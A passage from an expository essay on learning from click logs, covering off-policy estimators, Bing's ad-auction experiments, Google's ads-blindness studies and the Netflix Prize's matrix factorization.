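where *rᵢ* is the reward in event *i* and *pᵢ* is the recorded propensity. An item that the logging policy showed half as often as the new policy would gets double weight.

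Suppose a site showed article A on 900 of 1,000 visits and got 45 clicks, and showed B on the other 100 and got 8. If it chose A with probability 0.9 for every visitor, the estimates are

- always A: (45/0.9)/1,000 = 5%
- always B: (8/0.1)/1,000 = 8%

Simple division (45/900 and 8/100) gives the same answers, because the site's choice did not depend on the visitor. Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 visits came from finance readers, who saw B with probability 0.3, and 800 came from other people, who saw it with probability 0.05. Finance readers clicked on B 6 times in 60 views, and the others clicked twice in 40. The totals for B are still 8 clicks in 100 views, but the estimate for "always B" becomes (6/0.3 + 2/0.05)/1,000 = 6%. The raw figure of 8% was too high because the site had shown B mostly to finance readers, who clicked on it more often. If A got 7 clicks in 140 views from finance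 readers and 38 in 760 from the others, the estimate for "always A" stays at 5%.

This example also shows the method's weakness, which is that a few clicks can change the estimate substantially. Each click on B by someone outside finance counts as 20 clicks, so one more would have raised the estimate from 6% to 8%. Even in the simpler version, where B is always shown 10% of the time, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for "always B" and 0.7 for "always A", too large to conclude from the log that B is better. At a propensity of 0.001, a single click would count as 1,000. If the propensity were zero, the log would contain no clicks to weight, and collecting more data under the same policy would not help.

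### Adding a model of the reward

A model that predicts clicks has the opposite weakness. Its estimates are steady, but they may be steadily wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. If *m*(*x*, *a*) is the model's prediction and the new policy always picks a single item π(*x*), their *doubly robust* estimate is

*V̂*(π) = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*(*xᵢ*, π(*xᵢ*)) + **1**{π(*xᵢ*) = *aᵢ*} · (*rᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*))/*pᵢ*].

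The model predicts a reward for every visitor. When the new policy chooses the same action as the log, the indicator **1**{...} is 1, and the estimator uses the real reward to correct the prediction, with the usual weight. Otherwise the indicator is 0 and the prediction is unchanged.

The estimator is called doubly robust because its bias vanishes if either the model or the propensities are right. Suppose the true click rate is 5%, the model predicts 6%, and the true propensities are 90% of the recorded ones. The model alone is off by 1 point. IPS gives 4.5% on average, which is off by 0.5 points. The doubly robust estimate averages 6% + 0.9 × (5% − 6%) = 5.1%, which is off by only 0.1 points. This bias is the product of the model's error and the propensities' error, so it can still be large if both are badly wrong.

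To test this, Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets and hid all but one randomly chosen answer for each example, as a bandit log would. The doubly robust estimate had the smallest typical error, or tied for the smallest, on eight of them. On a dataset whose classes were the 26 letters, its error was 0.030, compared with 0.049 for IPS and 0.213 for the model alone. In another test, they estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from an unrepresentative sample of its users. The doubly robust estimate's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of IPS.

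The benefit is likely to be smaller for clicks, because a good model removes only the variance that comes from differences in *expected* reward and can't predict which particular person will click. In the example where B's click rate is a steady 10%, even a model with the exact click rate would reduce the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.7 points.

### Learning from the log

When a company searches millions of policies for the one with the best score on its old logs, it often picks one that the logs contain little data about. A policy very different from the logging policy has a few huge weights, so its score may be very good by luck. Scores are dependable for policies close to the logging policy, whose weights are near 1.

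Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed penalizing uncertain scores. They measure a loss, where lower is better, and choose the policy that minimizes

estimated loss + λ√(variance/*n*),

where the variance is that of the weighted losses in the log and λ sets how cautious to be. They also clip large weights, as engineers at Bing had done before them. On a dataset that calls for 14 yes-or-no labels per example, their logging policy got 5.55 labels wrong on average. Learning with IPS alone reduced this to 4.64, and adding the penalty reduced it to 4.48. A model trained on the complete answers got only 2.82 wrong, so bandit feedback was a poor substitute even with the better method. When the researchers made the logging policy less and less random, the advantage faded until the new policy merely equaled the old one's favorite choices.

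The penalty left another problem, which the same researchers addressed in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015). Suppose there are 100 items, the log is uniformly random, and each display earns a reward of 2 if the item is the right one and 1 otherwise. No policy can average more than 2. But a policy that has memorized the log can pick, for each visitor, the item that visitor saw. Every event then matches and gets a weight of 100, so IPS estimates the policy's value at 100 or more. The estimate is high because the weights are large, even though the policy has learned nothing about rewards. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*.

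The weights themselves give it away, because for an honestly chosen policy they average about 1. The *self-normalized* estimate therefore divides by their sum instead of by *n*:

*V̂*(π) = Σ *wᵢrᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = π(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)/*pᵢ*.

The self-normalized estimate always stays within the range of the rewards in the log, so the memorizing policy now scores between 1 and 2. (Replay already has this property for a fixed policy, since it divides by the number of kept events.) Self-normalizing adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows. On the 14-label dataset, it reduced the errors from 4.52 to 3.88 in a new set of runs. It also removed the older method's sensitivity to adding a constant to every loss, which should make no difference. On another dataset, adding a constant raised the older method's errors from about 2 wrong labels to 17 out of 22, which is worse than guessing, while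 the self-normalized version barely changed.

### The Criteo test-bed

All these learning experiments used classification data converted into simulated logs. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, released the first public dataset from a real system with accurate propensities, which covered 103 million advertisements from the company Criteo. Each advertisement was a banner with one to six slots. The system chose the products for these slots partly at random, and the reward was a click.

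They first checked whether the weights of a new policy averaged 1, as they should. For a policy that picks products at random, the average was 0.98 on banners with one slot, but 0.51 with six slots and 0.37 with five. A banner's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it can become tiny when there are many slots. The average inverse propensity was about 12 for one slot and 3.5 billion for six, and the averages fell short of 1 because banners that would have carried enormous weight never appeared in the log. Self-normalizing made the estimate worse. On five-slot banners, where Criteo's own policy had a click rate of 1.26%, plain IPS estimated a rate of 0.59% for the random policy and the self-normalized version estimated 1.57%, though random products are unlikely to have beaten Criteo's choices.

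Lefortier and colleagues therefore compared learning methods only on banners with one slot:

| Policy | Estimated clicks per 10,000 ads | 99% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random products | 44.7 | ±2.1 |
| Model that predicts clicks | 48.4 | ±3.3 |
| Criteo's logging policy | 53.5 | ±0.2 |
| IPS | 54.1 | ±2.5 |
| Doubly robust | 57.4 | ±14.0 |
| Counterfactual risk minimization | 58.0 | ±3.4 |

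Ordinary click prediction did worse than the policy already in service, and only counterfactual risk minimization did clearly better. The doubly robust policy's margin of error is so large that it may have been as good as counterfactual risk minimization or no better than showing random products. The figures are also IPS estimates, and nobody tested the policies on live users, so the experiment only shows that the methods do well when judged by the kind of estimate they are built on.

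### Where the methods stand now

A decade later, live tests are still the final check on a new policy. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, calls them the gold standard and uses off-policy weights to reduce the traffic they need. If the old and new policies would show a visitor the same item, that visitor's click adds only noise to the comparison, so the weights remove it. When two deterministic policies agree on 90% of visits, a test could need as little as a tenth of the usual traffic, provided clicks are about equally noisy on all visits. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports similar reductions.

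Konishi (2026) argues in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that offline estimates, though usually less accurate than live ones, can identify the better of two algorithms more often. Both offline estimates use the same log, so an unusual batch of visitors tends to shift them in the same direction and leave their ranking unchanged. In a live test, each algorithm serves different visitors, so chance differences between the two groups can change the ranking.

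Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, subtracting a well-chosen constant from every reward, applying the weights, and adding the constant back is at least as accurate as self-normalization. They still regard self-normalization as a convenient default for very small samples.

Logs from language-model agents are harder to use because they may come from a mixture of models whose probabilities are unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by training a simulator, an approach Li and colleagues were trying to avoid in 2011.

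### What the method requires of a signal

Every estimator since replay needs the same four entries for each event: the situation, the item shown, the probability of showing it, and the reward. Clicks fit this format with almost no extra work because the server already records them, each click belongs to one item, and the reward is 0 if no click arrives within a few minutes.

Survey answers don't fit this method well, because an unanswered survey is another missing reward, not a reward of zero. IPS can correct for this by also dividing by the probability of an answer, but the weights can then become very large. If the site shows an item with probability 0.1 and gets an answer with probability 0.0001 (Kuaishou's rate was even lower), the weight is 100,000. Although the company knows how often it asks, it also has to estimate the probability of an answer.

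The method suits some kinds of behavior no better than it suits judgments. A subscriber who cancels in March has seen hundreds of items since January, and the probability of that whole sequence is a product of hundreds of probabilities. The estimate is therefore unreliable for the same reason as with the six-slot banners, where the product was much shorter. The method works best for quick responses to single items, not for behavior in general.

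The mathematics allows rewards other than clicks. Jeunen and Gupta state that the reward can be explicit or implicit feedback, and the introduction to the doubly robust paper uses a survey with nonresponse as its example. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used star ratings from seven students, who rated 280 of 350 replies from a chatbot. The researchers had to estimate both the chatbot's propensities and each reply's chance of getting a rating. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot whose engineers cared most about whether it had solved the user's problem, but most users did not answer that question. The engineers trained a model on the answers they had, filled in the rest with its predictions, and got better results than from the real answers alone. Machine translation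 researchers have also used this family of estimators.

A company can pay raters to judge any item, including one that no user has seen, and then has no missing rewards to estimate. Off-policy methods largely compensate for these missing rewards in behavioral data, so a team that relied on raters would have had much less use for them.

These methods therefore plausibly helped keep companies training on clicks, because they made clicks, which were already cheap to collect, more useful. They can't have started the practice at Yahoo, which was choosing articles by click rate in 2008, three years before the replay and doubly robust papers. Writing about search engines, recommenders and advertising in 2016, Lefortier and colleagues call training on expert judgments the "industry standard" and present learning from logs as the alternative. That description does not fit Yahoo's front page, but it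 suggests that practice varied across the web industry.

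## Causal analysis of advertising at Bing

Search engines sell the advertisements around their results by auction. Running the auction is harder than running Yahoo's news module was, because the software sets prices as well as choosing what to show, and both users and advertisers change their behavior in response. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how this software worked at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and how Bing's engineers predicted the effects of changing it.

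### The auction

An advertiser submits an ad, some keywords, and a *bid*, which is the most it will pay for a click from somebody whose search matches the keywords. Every search then starts an auction:

1. The engine finds the ads whose keywords match the search.
2. A statistical model estimates the probability *q* that the user will click on each ad. The engine multiplies this by the bid *b* to get the ad's *rank score*, *r* = *bq*.
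3. The engine picks the arrangement of ads with the highest total score. To appear in the "mainline", the prominent spot above the search results, an ad's score must reach a minimum called the *reserve price*. Other ads can still appear in the sidebar.
4. If the user clicks, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its ad in the same place. Economists call this rule the *generalized second-price auction*.

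Here is an invented example with a reserve of 0.05, which ignores the fact that higher positions get more clicks:

| Ad | Bid | Predicted click rate | Rank score | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 12% | 0.12 | $0.83 |
| B | $2.00 | 5% | 0.10 | $1.00 |
| C | $4.00 | 1% | 0.04 | not in the mainline |

Ad A stays ahead of B as long as its bid times 0.12 is at least 0.10, so it pays 83 cents per click. B only has to reach the reserve, which takes a bid of $1.00, so it pays $1.00 per click. C misses the mainline despite the highest bid. On average, the mainline earns 10 cents per page from A and 5 cents from B.

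Lowering the reserve to 0.03 would let C into the mainline at $3.00 per click. B would then pay only 80 cents, because it would just have to beat C. The mainline's expected revenue would still rise from 15 to 17 cents, but the user would see an extra ad that 99 people in 100 ignore.

### Predicting clicks because clicks are what advertisers buy

The auction can't run without an estimate of *q*, so the ad companies trained models to predict clicks. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the model behind Google's search ads. Each training example is an ad that a user saw, with a label *y* of 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The model gives each feature of the search and the ad a weight, adds up the weights, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Training minimizes the *log loss*,

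−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to what the user did. Each example changes the weights in proportion to *p* − *y*. If the model predicted 5%, a click therefore moves them 19 times as far as a non-click, and in the opposite direction.

The model had billions of weights and made many billions of predictions a day. Because most ads get no click, the engineers trained it on every search that led to a click but only a fraction of the rest, and counted each search in that fraction more heavily to compensate.

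The predictions also had to be *calibrated*, meaning that ads with a predicted click rate of 5% should get clicks about 5% of the time. For a news page, ranking the articles correctly is enough, but an ad auction multiplies the predicted click rate by the bid. If ad A's true click rate were 6% instead of the predicted 12%, it would still win first place at 83 cents per click, but the engine would earn 5 cents from it per page instead of 10. Google added a final step that adjusted predicted click rates to match observed ones.

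Facebook also trained its advertising model to predict clicks. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model for a site with more than 750 million daily users and a million advertisers. The model combined decision trees with the type of model that Google used, and outperformed either method alone by more than 3%. According to the paper, click prediction is central to online advertising because advertisers bid and pay only for measurable responses, such as clicks.

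Yahoo used clicks as a proxy for what readers wanted, but in an auction that charges by the click, advertisers are buying the clicks themselves. Even if paid judges had rated each ad's relevance, the search engine would have had to convert their ratings into click probabilities before it could set prices. Advertising companies therefore had their own reason to train on clicks and didn't need to copy the practice from anyone. That reason doesn't apply to articles or videos that nobody pays for by the click.

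In a conference talk about Google's system, McMahan and colleagues argued that charging by the click also aligns the search engine's interests with the user's. The engine earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks on, so it has a reason to show relevant ads. This argument is good for irrelevant ads but weaker for deceptive ones. Bottou and colleagues mention advertisers whose misleading ads attracted many clicks and sent people to spam sites. Partly for this reason, ad engines added terms for relevance and user satisfaction to the rank score, based on further statistical models.

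### Why the raw logs misled

Suppose an engineer at Bing wants to improve the click model. At the time, it predicted clicks on each ad without considering the other ads on the page. Would it help to tell the model how attractive the top ad is when it predicts clicks on the second one? Bottou and colleagues looked for the answer in three hours of logs. They took 2,000 pages on which the top ad had a low predicted click rate and 2,000 on which it had a high one, and counted clicks on the *second* ad:

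| Top ad's predicted click rate | Second ad's click rate, all pages | Pages where the second ad's own predicted rate was low | Pages where it was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad was clicked more often below an attractive top ad. But when the researchers split the pages by whether the second ad's own predicted click rate was high or low, it was clicked less often below an attractive top ad in both groups. This reversal, an example of *Simpson's paradox*, happened because the second ad's predicted rate was high on 25% of the pages with an attractive top ad but on only about 9% of the other pages.

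The mixes probably differ because users wanted different things. Somebody searching for car insurance is more likely to click on any ad than somebody searching for a poem, so both ads have higher click rates on commercial searches. Comparing pages with similar second ads partly removes this effect, and the remaining difference suggests that an attractive top ad takes clicks away from the one below it.

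Bottou and colleagues compare this to a medical study in which a newer treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, although surgery did better on both small and large stones. Doctors had given the newer treatment mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat. The doctors knew the size of the stones, but Bing had no record of what its users wanted, and a predicted click rate is only a rough substitute. Other unrecorded causes could reverse the result again. The samples are also small, and none of the three differences in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table therefore illustrates the danger of reading raw logs better than it shows how ads affect each other.

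Even with a correct answer, the engineer wouldn't have known whether to change the model. If attractive top ads do take clicks from the ads below them, a more accurate model would predict fewer clicks on second ads in commercial searches. Some of those ads would then fall below the reserve and move to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. Bottou and colleagues expected that Bing would probably lose both clicks and money as a result, even though its click predictions had improved. Engineers could lower the reserves to compensate, but they couldn't tell from the logs how much to lower them.

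An A/B test would answer the question, but each test typically took a couple of months. Advertisers are also hard to divide into separate groups, because several compete in every auction.

### Replacing one part of the system

The Bing team's alternative starts with a list of what causes what on a single page:

- What the user wants determines the search.
- The search determines which ads are eligible and what their bids are.
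- The search and the ads determine the scores, which include both the predicted click rates and the reserves.
- The ads, bids and scores determine which ads appear and what a click on each would cost.
- The ads on the page and what the user wants determine the clicks.
- The clicks and prices determine the revenue.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The engineers knew how most of these steps worked because they had programmed them, but they didn't know how people choose what to type or click on.

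They could estimate the effect of a change anyway. The probability of everything that happens on a page is the product of one factor for each step. If engineers replace the part that computes the scores, only that factor changes, and all the others cancel when they divide the new probability by the old one. The weight for a page in the log is therefore

*w* = *P*\*(scores | search, ads) / *P*(scores | search, ads),

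where *P* describes the system that produced the log and *P*\* the proposed one. The average of *w* times the number of clicks estimates how many clicks per page the new system would have received. This is inverse propensity weighting applied to one component of a larger system. The unknown factors for human behavior cancel along with the rest, so nobody has to model them. As always with such weights, the old system must have made its choices partly at random.

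To keep a few huge weights from dominating the estimate, Bottou and colleagues set any weight above a cutoff *R* to zero and called the results *clipped weights*. They used the fifth-largest weight in the data as *R*. The theory requires choosing the cutoff before seeing the data, but they report that their method gave consistent results in practice.

Clipping makes the estimate steadier but too low, because it ignores pages that the new system would produce often and the old one rarely did. Without clipping, the weights average 1, so if the clipped weights average 0.99, about 1% of the new system's pages are left out of the estimate. Suppose the clipped estimate is 0.30 clicks per page and no page can get more than two clicks. The missing 1% could then add up to 0.02 clicks per page, so apart from sampling error the true value lies between 0.30 and 0.32.

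The paper calls the range due to missing pages the *inner confidence interval*. The *outer confidence interval* covers ordinary sampling error in the clipped estimate, for example from 0.29 to 0.31. An engineer who sees a wide outer interval should keep collecting data in the same way. A wide inner interval means the experiment rarely included the conditions in question, so the engineer should change the randomization.

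Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalized estimates when a log covers some conditions poorly, as Criteo's log did for banners with many slots. Self-normalizing amounts to assuming that the missing pages resemble the ones in the log.

### The reserve-price experiment

The team tested the method on Bing's mainline reserves. Before arranging the ads on a page, the engine multiplied all the reserves by a random number

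*m* = ρ exp(−σ²/2 + σε),

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. This gives *m* a *log-normal* distribution with mean ρ. With ρ = 1 and σ = 0.3, the reserves were unchanged on average, and about 95% of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment ran for five weeks and covered 22 million result pages.

The researchers estimated what would have happened with reserves 18% lower by reweighting these pages as if the multipliers had come from a distribution with a mean of 0.82. By the formula above, a page with a multiplier of 0.5 gets a weight of about 3.4, and one with a multiplier of 1.2 gets a weight of about 0.5. The same pages can be reweighted to estimate the effects of other changes, including different reserves for different types of search.

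The team checked the method by lowering the reserves by about 18% on a second, equally large set of pages during the same weeks. The predictions closely matched the measured number of mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page. A comparison with a third group of pages, which had no randomization, showed that randomizing the reserves slightly increased the number of mainline ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

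This is stronger evidence than the Criteo researchers had, because the predictions were compared with a live result. But it is only one comparison, and an 18% cut is well within the range of multipliers that the experiment tried often. The inner intervals widened quickly for larger changes, so they at least showed that the estimates were becoming less certain.

The causal graph also helped narrow those intervals. Users see the ads but not the reserves, so a reserve affects clicks only by changing which ads appear. The researchers could therefore compare how likely each system was to show the ads on a given page, rather than how likely it was to draw the multiplier used for that page. Suppose a page with a multiplier of 0.5 would have shown the same ads with any multiplier below 0.9. The old system had a 42% chance of drawing such a multiplier and the new one has a 68% chance, so the page's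 weight falls from 3.4 to 1.6. Many pages have no eligible ads whatever the reserve, so their weight is exactly 1. This change greatly extended the range of reserves for which the same log gave accurate estimates.

### The isolation assumption

All these estimates describe what would have happened if neither users nor advertisers had reacted to the change. Bottou and colleagues call this the *isolation assumption*. It lets them treat every page as a separate trial, as Yahoo's bandits treated every visit. But each page slightly affects what users do later and what advertisers bid, and these effects become measurable after a few weeks. To match the assumption, the reserve experiment randomized page views instead of users, so that no user would consistently see more ads than usual and tire of them.

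Bottou and colleagues warn that under this assumption, revenue alone is not enough to measure success, because a search engine can easily raise it in ways that harm users and advertisers. Showing too many irrelevant ads leads people to ignore ads or switch to a competitor. Bing once had a ranking bug that raised revenue by making the search results worse. The researchers therefore also wanted measures of satisfaction, such as an estimate of how much advertisers gain from the auction beyond what they pay, and ad relevance ratings from human judges, who can mark down a misleading ad that attracts many clicks. Bing's engineers thus used a model of clicks to run the auction and deliberate human judgments to check whether a change was harmful.

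The team also avoided using revenue as the target when it tuned the auction automatically. It adjusted the reserves and an exponent α that changes the rank score from *bq* to roughly *bq*^α. An exponent below 1 gives the bid more influence relative to the predicted click rate, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, α = 0.5 would put ad B ahead of ad A. Using 12 million pages from a four-week experiment, the team searched for the settings that maximized the estimated value of the ads to advertisers, with a limit on the average number of mainline ads. Raising prices doesn't increase this value, since it only moves money from advertisers to Bing. The limit protected users from seeing too many ads but didn't prevent bad ads from being shown.

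Bottou and colleagues then proposed a way to drop half of the isolation assumption by predicting how advertisers would react. The method assumes that advertisers have already settled on their best bids. If a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser ten more clicks a day and cost $15 more, a click must be worth about $1.50 to that advertiser, or a different bid would have been better. Once engineers know these values, they can calculate how bids would shift after a small change to the auction. Bing couldn't randomize bids, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on what they actually bid. But randomly raising or lowering an ad's predicted click rate has the same effect on which ads appear, so it provides the necessary data. The method doesn't work for advertisers whose ads rarely appear or who bid far more than they expect to pay.

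For users, the paper only proposed that engineers design experiments to measure how people respond over time to better or worse ads.

### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

Google had been running experiments of this kind. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied *ads blindness*, in which people become less likely to click on ads because of the ads they have seen, and its opposite, *ads sightedness*.

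An ordinary A/B test can't easily measure user learning, even if it runs for months. If version B of a search page shows more ads than version A, any difference in clicks between the two groups mixes the direct effect of the extra ads with the effect of what users have learned. The direct effect is usually much larger, and it changes with the season and other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that they found it basically impossible to correct for these changes with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

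Their first solution was to show both groups the same page after the test. If people who had seen version B for three months still clicked less than the others, the difference had to come from what they had seen before. But the researchers learned nothing until the test was over.

The second solution gave results during the test. Google identified browsers by *cookies*, small files that websites store on a user's device. One group of cookies got version B throughout. Every day, the researchers also gave version B, for that day only, to a new random group from a large pool that normally got version A. On any given day, the two groups saw the same version and differed only in what they had seen before. If the long-term group clicked on 3.0% of ads and the one-day group on 3.2%, the long-term group had become about 6% less likely to click. A version that raised revenue by 5% at first would then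 end up lowering it by about 1%, since 1.05 × 0.94 is 0.987.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the ads they had seen, and gradually settled at a new level. The researchers also built models that predicted these long-term effects from short-term measurements, and found that the effects depended on the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. There was very little data to train the models, since each data point was a study that usually took about three months, and the models did not cover changes to the page's design.

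The method only follows people who keep their cookies for months, and they may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that a flaw of this sort would be unlikely to produce effects that ad quality reliably predicts. This is a reasonable argument that the effects are real, but it doesn't show that people who delete their cookies learn at the same rate. LinkedIn avoided the problem by using member accounts instead of cookies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) applied Google's design to the ads in members' feeds and separated what members learned from how advertisers responded.

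The findings led Google to change its auction's ranking function in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. They also led the company to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run, even if short tests support it.

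Google made these changes without replacing clicks as a training target. Two years after the new ranking function, the model that McMahan and colleagues described was still trained to predict clicks. Google had changed how its auction used these predictions and how the company evaluated experiments. The evidence for the changes was also behavioral, since the studies measured users' satisfaction by whether they kept clicking on ads. Google's experience suggests that a company can correct some of the faults of short-term behavioral signals by measuring behavior over a longer period.

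How much longer depends on the product. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners of the music-streaming service Pandora over 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have shown.

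## Netflix: from predicting stars to predicting viewing

Netflix earned its revenue from subscriptions, not clicks. While its main business was mailing DVDs, it trained its recommender on star ratings, which are deliberate judgments. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that Netflix relied on ratings because they were the main sign that a member had watched a film, since members could keep a disc for weeks and return it unwatched.

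Netflix introduced its recommender, Cinematch, in 2000. Cinematch used members' past ratings to predict how many stars each member would give other films. Gib Biddle, a former vice president of product at Netflix, recalls in *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization* that only one engineer was working on the algorithm in 2006. Netflix therefore offered outsiders a prize for improving it.

### The Netflix Prize

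On October 2, 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings and promised a million dollars to the first team that could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes the data. The one-to-five-star ratings came from 480,189 anonymous members and covered 17,770 films, but 98.8% of the possible member-film pairs had no rating.

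Netflix listed another 2.8 million pairs without their ratings, which contestants had to predict. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on half of these pairs, and scores on the other half, the test set, decided the prize. This kept teams from winning by adjusting their programs to the leaderboard.

The score was the *root mean squared error* (RMSE),

RMSE = √(Σ(*r* − *r̂*)²/*n*),

where *r* is the actual rating, *r̂* is the prediction and *n* is the number of predictions. Because of the squaring, one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star. A program that predicted each film's average rating for everybody scored about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, so the winner had to reach 0.8572, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

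Winning the Netflix Prize took almost three years. On July 26, 2009, a team named BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted predictions with an error of 0.8567. A rival team, The Ensemble, matched this score to four decimal places but won nothing because it submitted 20 minutes later.

The contest drew more than 50,000 participants and released a dataset orders of magnitude larger than any earlier public one. Researchers worked on the data they could get, which probably helps explain why academic research concentrated on ratings while companies had mostly behavioral data.

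### Matrix factorization

The most successful single method was *matrix factorization*. Koren, Bell and Volinsky, all members of the winning team, explain how it works in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009).

The method first accounts for some films getting higher ratings than others and some people rating more generously than others. Suppose the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 less than the average member. A first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. Researchers call the two adjustments *biases*.

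This estimate takes no account of Joe's taste. The model therefore gives every film *i* a short list of numbers *q*ᵢ and every member *u* a list *p*ᵤ of the same length. Each position in the lists stands for some quality, or *factor*, that films have and people like or dislike. The full prediction is

*r̂* = μ + *b*ᵢ + *b*ᵤ + *q*ᵢ·*p*ᵤ,

where μ is the overall average and the *b*'s are the biases. To continue the example with invented numbers, let the first factor be romance and the second action. If *Titanic* has the values (1.0, 0.5) and Joe has (−0.9, 0.2), the last term is 1.0 × (−0.9) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.8. Joe dislikes romance, and the ship's sinking makes up for only a little of it, so the prediction falls to 3.1 stars.

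Nobody tells the program which factors to use or what any film is like. It chooses all the biases and lists to minimize

Σ(*r* − *r̂*)² + λ(‖*q*ᵢ‖² + ‖*p*ᵤ‖² + *b*ᵢ² + *b*ᵤ²),

where the sum runs over the *known* ratings only. The second part penalizes large values. Without it, the model could fit a member's three ratings perfectly with wild numbers that would predict the fourth one badly.

A contestant who wrote under the name Simon Funk popularized a simple way to do this. The program goes through the ratings one at a time, computes the error *e* = *r* − *r̂*, and nudges every number in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The update for a member's list, for instance, is

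*p*ᵤ ← *p*ᵤ + γ(*e* *q*ᵢ − λ*p*ᵤ).

The steps are small. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell used γ = 0.005 and λ = 0.02 on the Netflix data. If Joe gives *Titanic* two stars, the error is −1.1, and these values move his bias from −0.3 to about −0.305.

With 100 factors, the model summarizes a table of 8.5 billion cells using about 50 million numbers. People can also make sense of some of the factors. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the most important factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The next factor separated quirky independent films from formulaic Hollywood ones.

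### Which films people choose to rate

The best models in the contest didn't learn only from the stars. A member who has rated eight horror films is probably interested in horror, even if most of them got two stars. A model called SVD++ uses this information by giving each film *j* a second list of numbers, *y*ⱼ, and adding these to the member's own list:

*r̂* = μ + *b*ᵢ + *b*ᵤ + *q*ᵢ·(*p*ᵤ + (1/√*n*) Σ *y*ⱼ).

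The sum runs over the *n* films the member has rated, and each film contributes the same *y*ⱼ whatever score the member gave it. Dividing by √*n* keeps the sum from growing too large for members who have rated thousands of films.

Koren and Bell report that this significantly improved accuracy. It helps most with members who have rated few films, because little else is known about their tastes. In Koren and colleagues' tests, adding biases to plain factorization reduced the error, adding the list of rated films reduced it again, and letting biases and tastes change over time reduced it further.

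Rating a film is giving feedback, so a list of rated films is not a behavioral signal in the same sense as a click. But the list does show which films members chose. Koren and Bell say that rental histories would have been the natural choice of behavioral data, but Netflix had not released any. Contestants still had to predict the ratings members deliberately gave, and they used behavior as an input to help predict them.

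### What a low error did not guarantee

Contestants only had to predict ratings that members had given. People choose which films to watch and which of those to rate, so the missing ratings are not a random sample of all ratings. If 500 fans rate a cult horror film and their average is 4.5 stars, the model gives the film a large positive bias and may then predict a high rating for people who can't stand horror. The test set would hardly ever expose this mistake, because those people don't rent or rate the film.

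Yahoo and Bing solved a similar problem with missing clicks by randomizing what users saw and recording the probabilities. At Netflix, members chose which titles to rate, and nobody knew the probabilities of those choices.

Star ratings are also inconsistent. If a member would give a film three stars on half of all evenings and four on the other half, the best possible prediction is 3.5, which is wrong by half a star every time. In general, if a person's ratings of the same film vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ, no model can get its RMSE below σ. Recommender researchers call this limit the *magic barrier*. Amatriain, a Netflix engineer, puts the barrier fairly close to the prize-winning score in *Big & Personal* (2013), an account of the company's recommender. Feuerverger and colleagues agree that a 10% improvement was about the most anyone could have achieved with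 this data.

The rating scale also shifts over time. Average ratings at Netflix rose noticeably from the beginning of 2004, and Feuerverger and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a change in how Netflix defined the ratings, the introduction of a recommender, a change in the membership or something else. A person's standards may also drift, so that a film they would have given four stars last year gets three now. Several people in a household may also rate from the same account.

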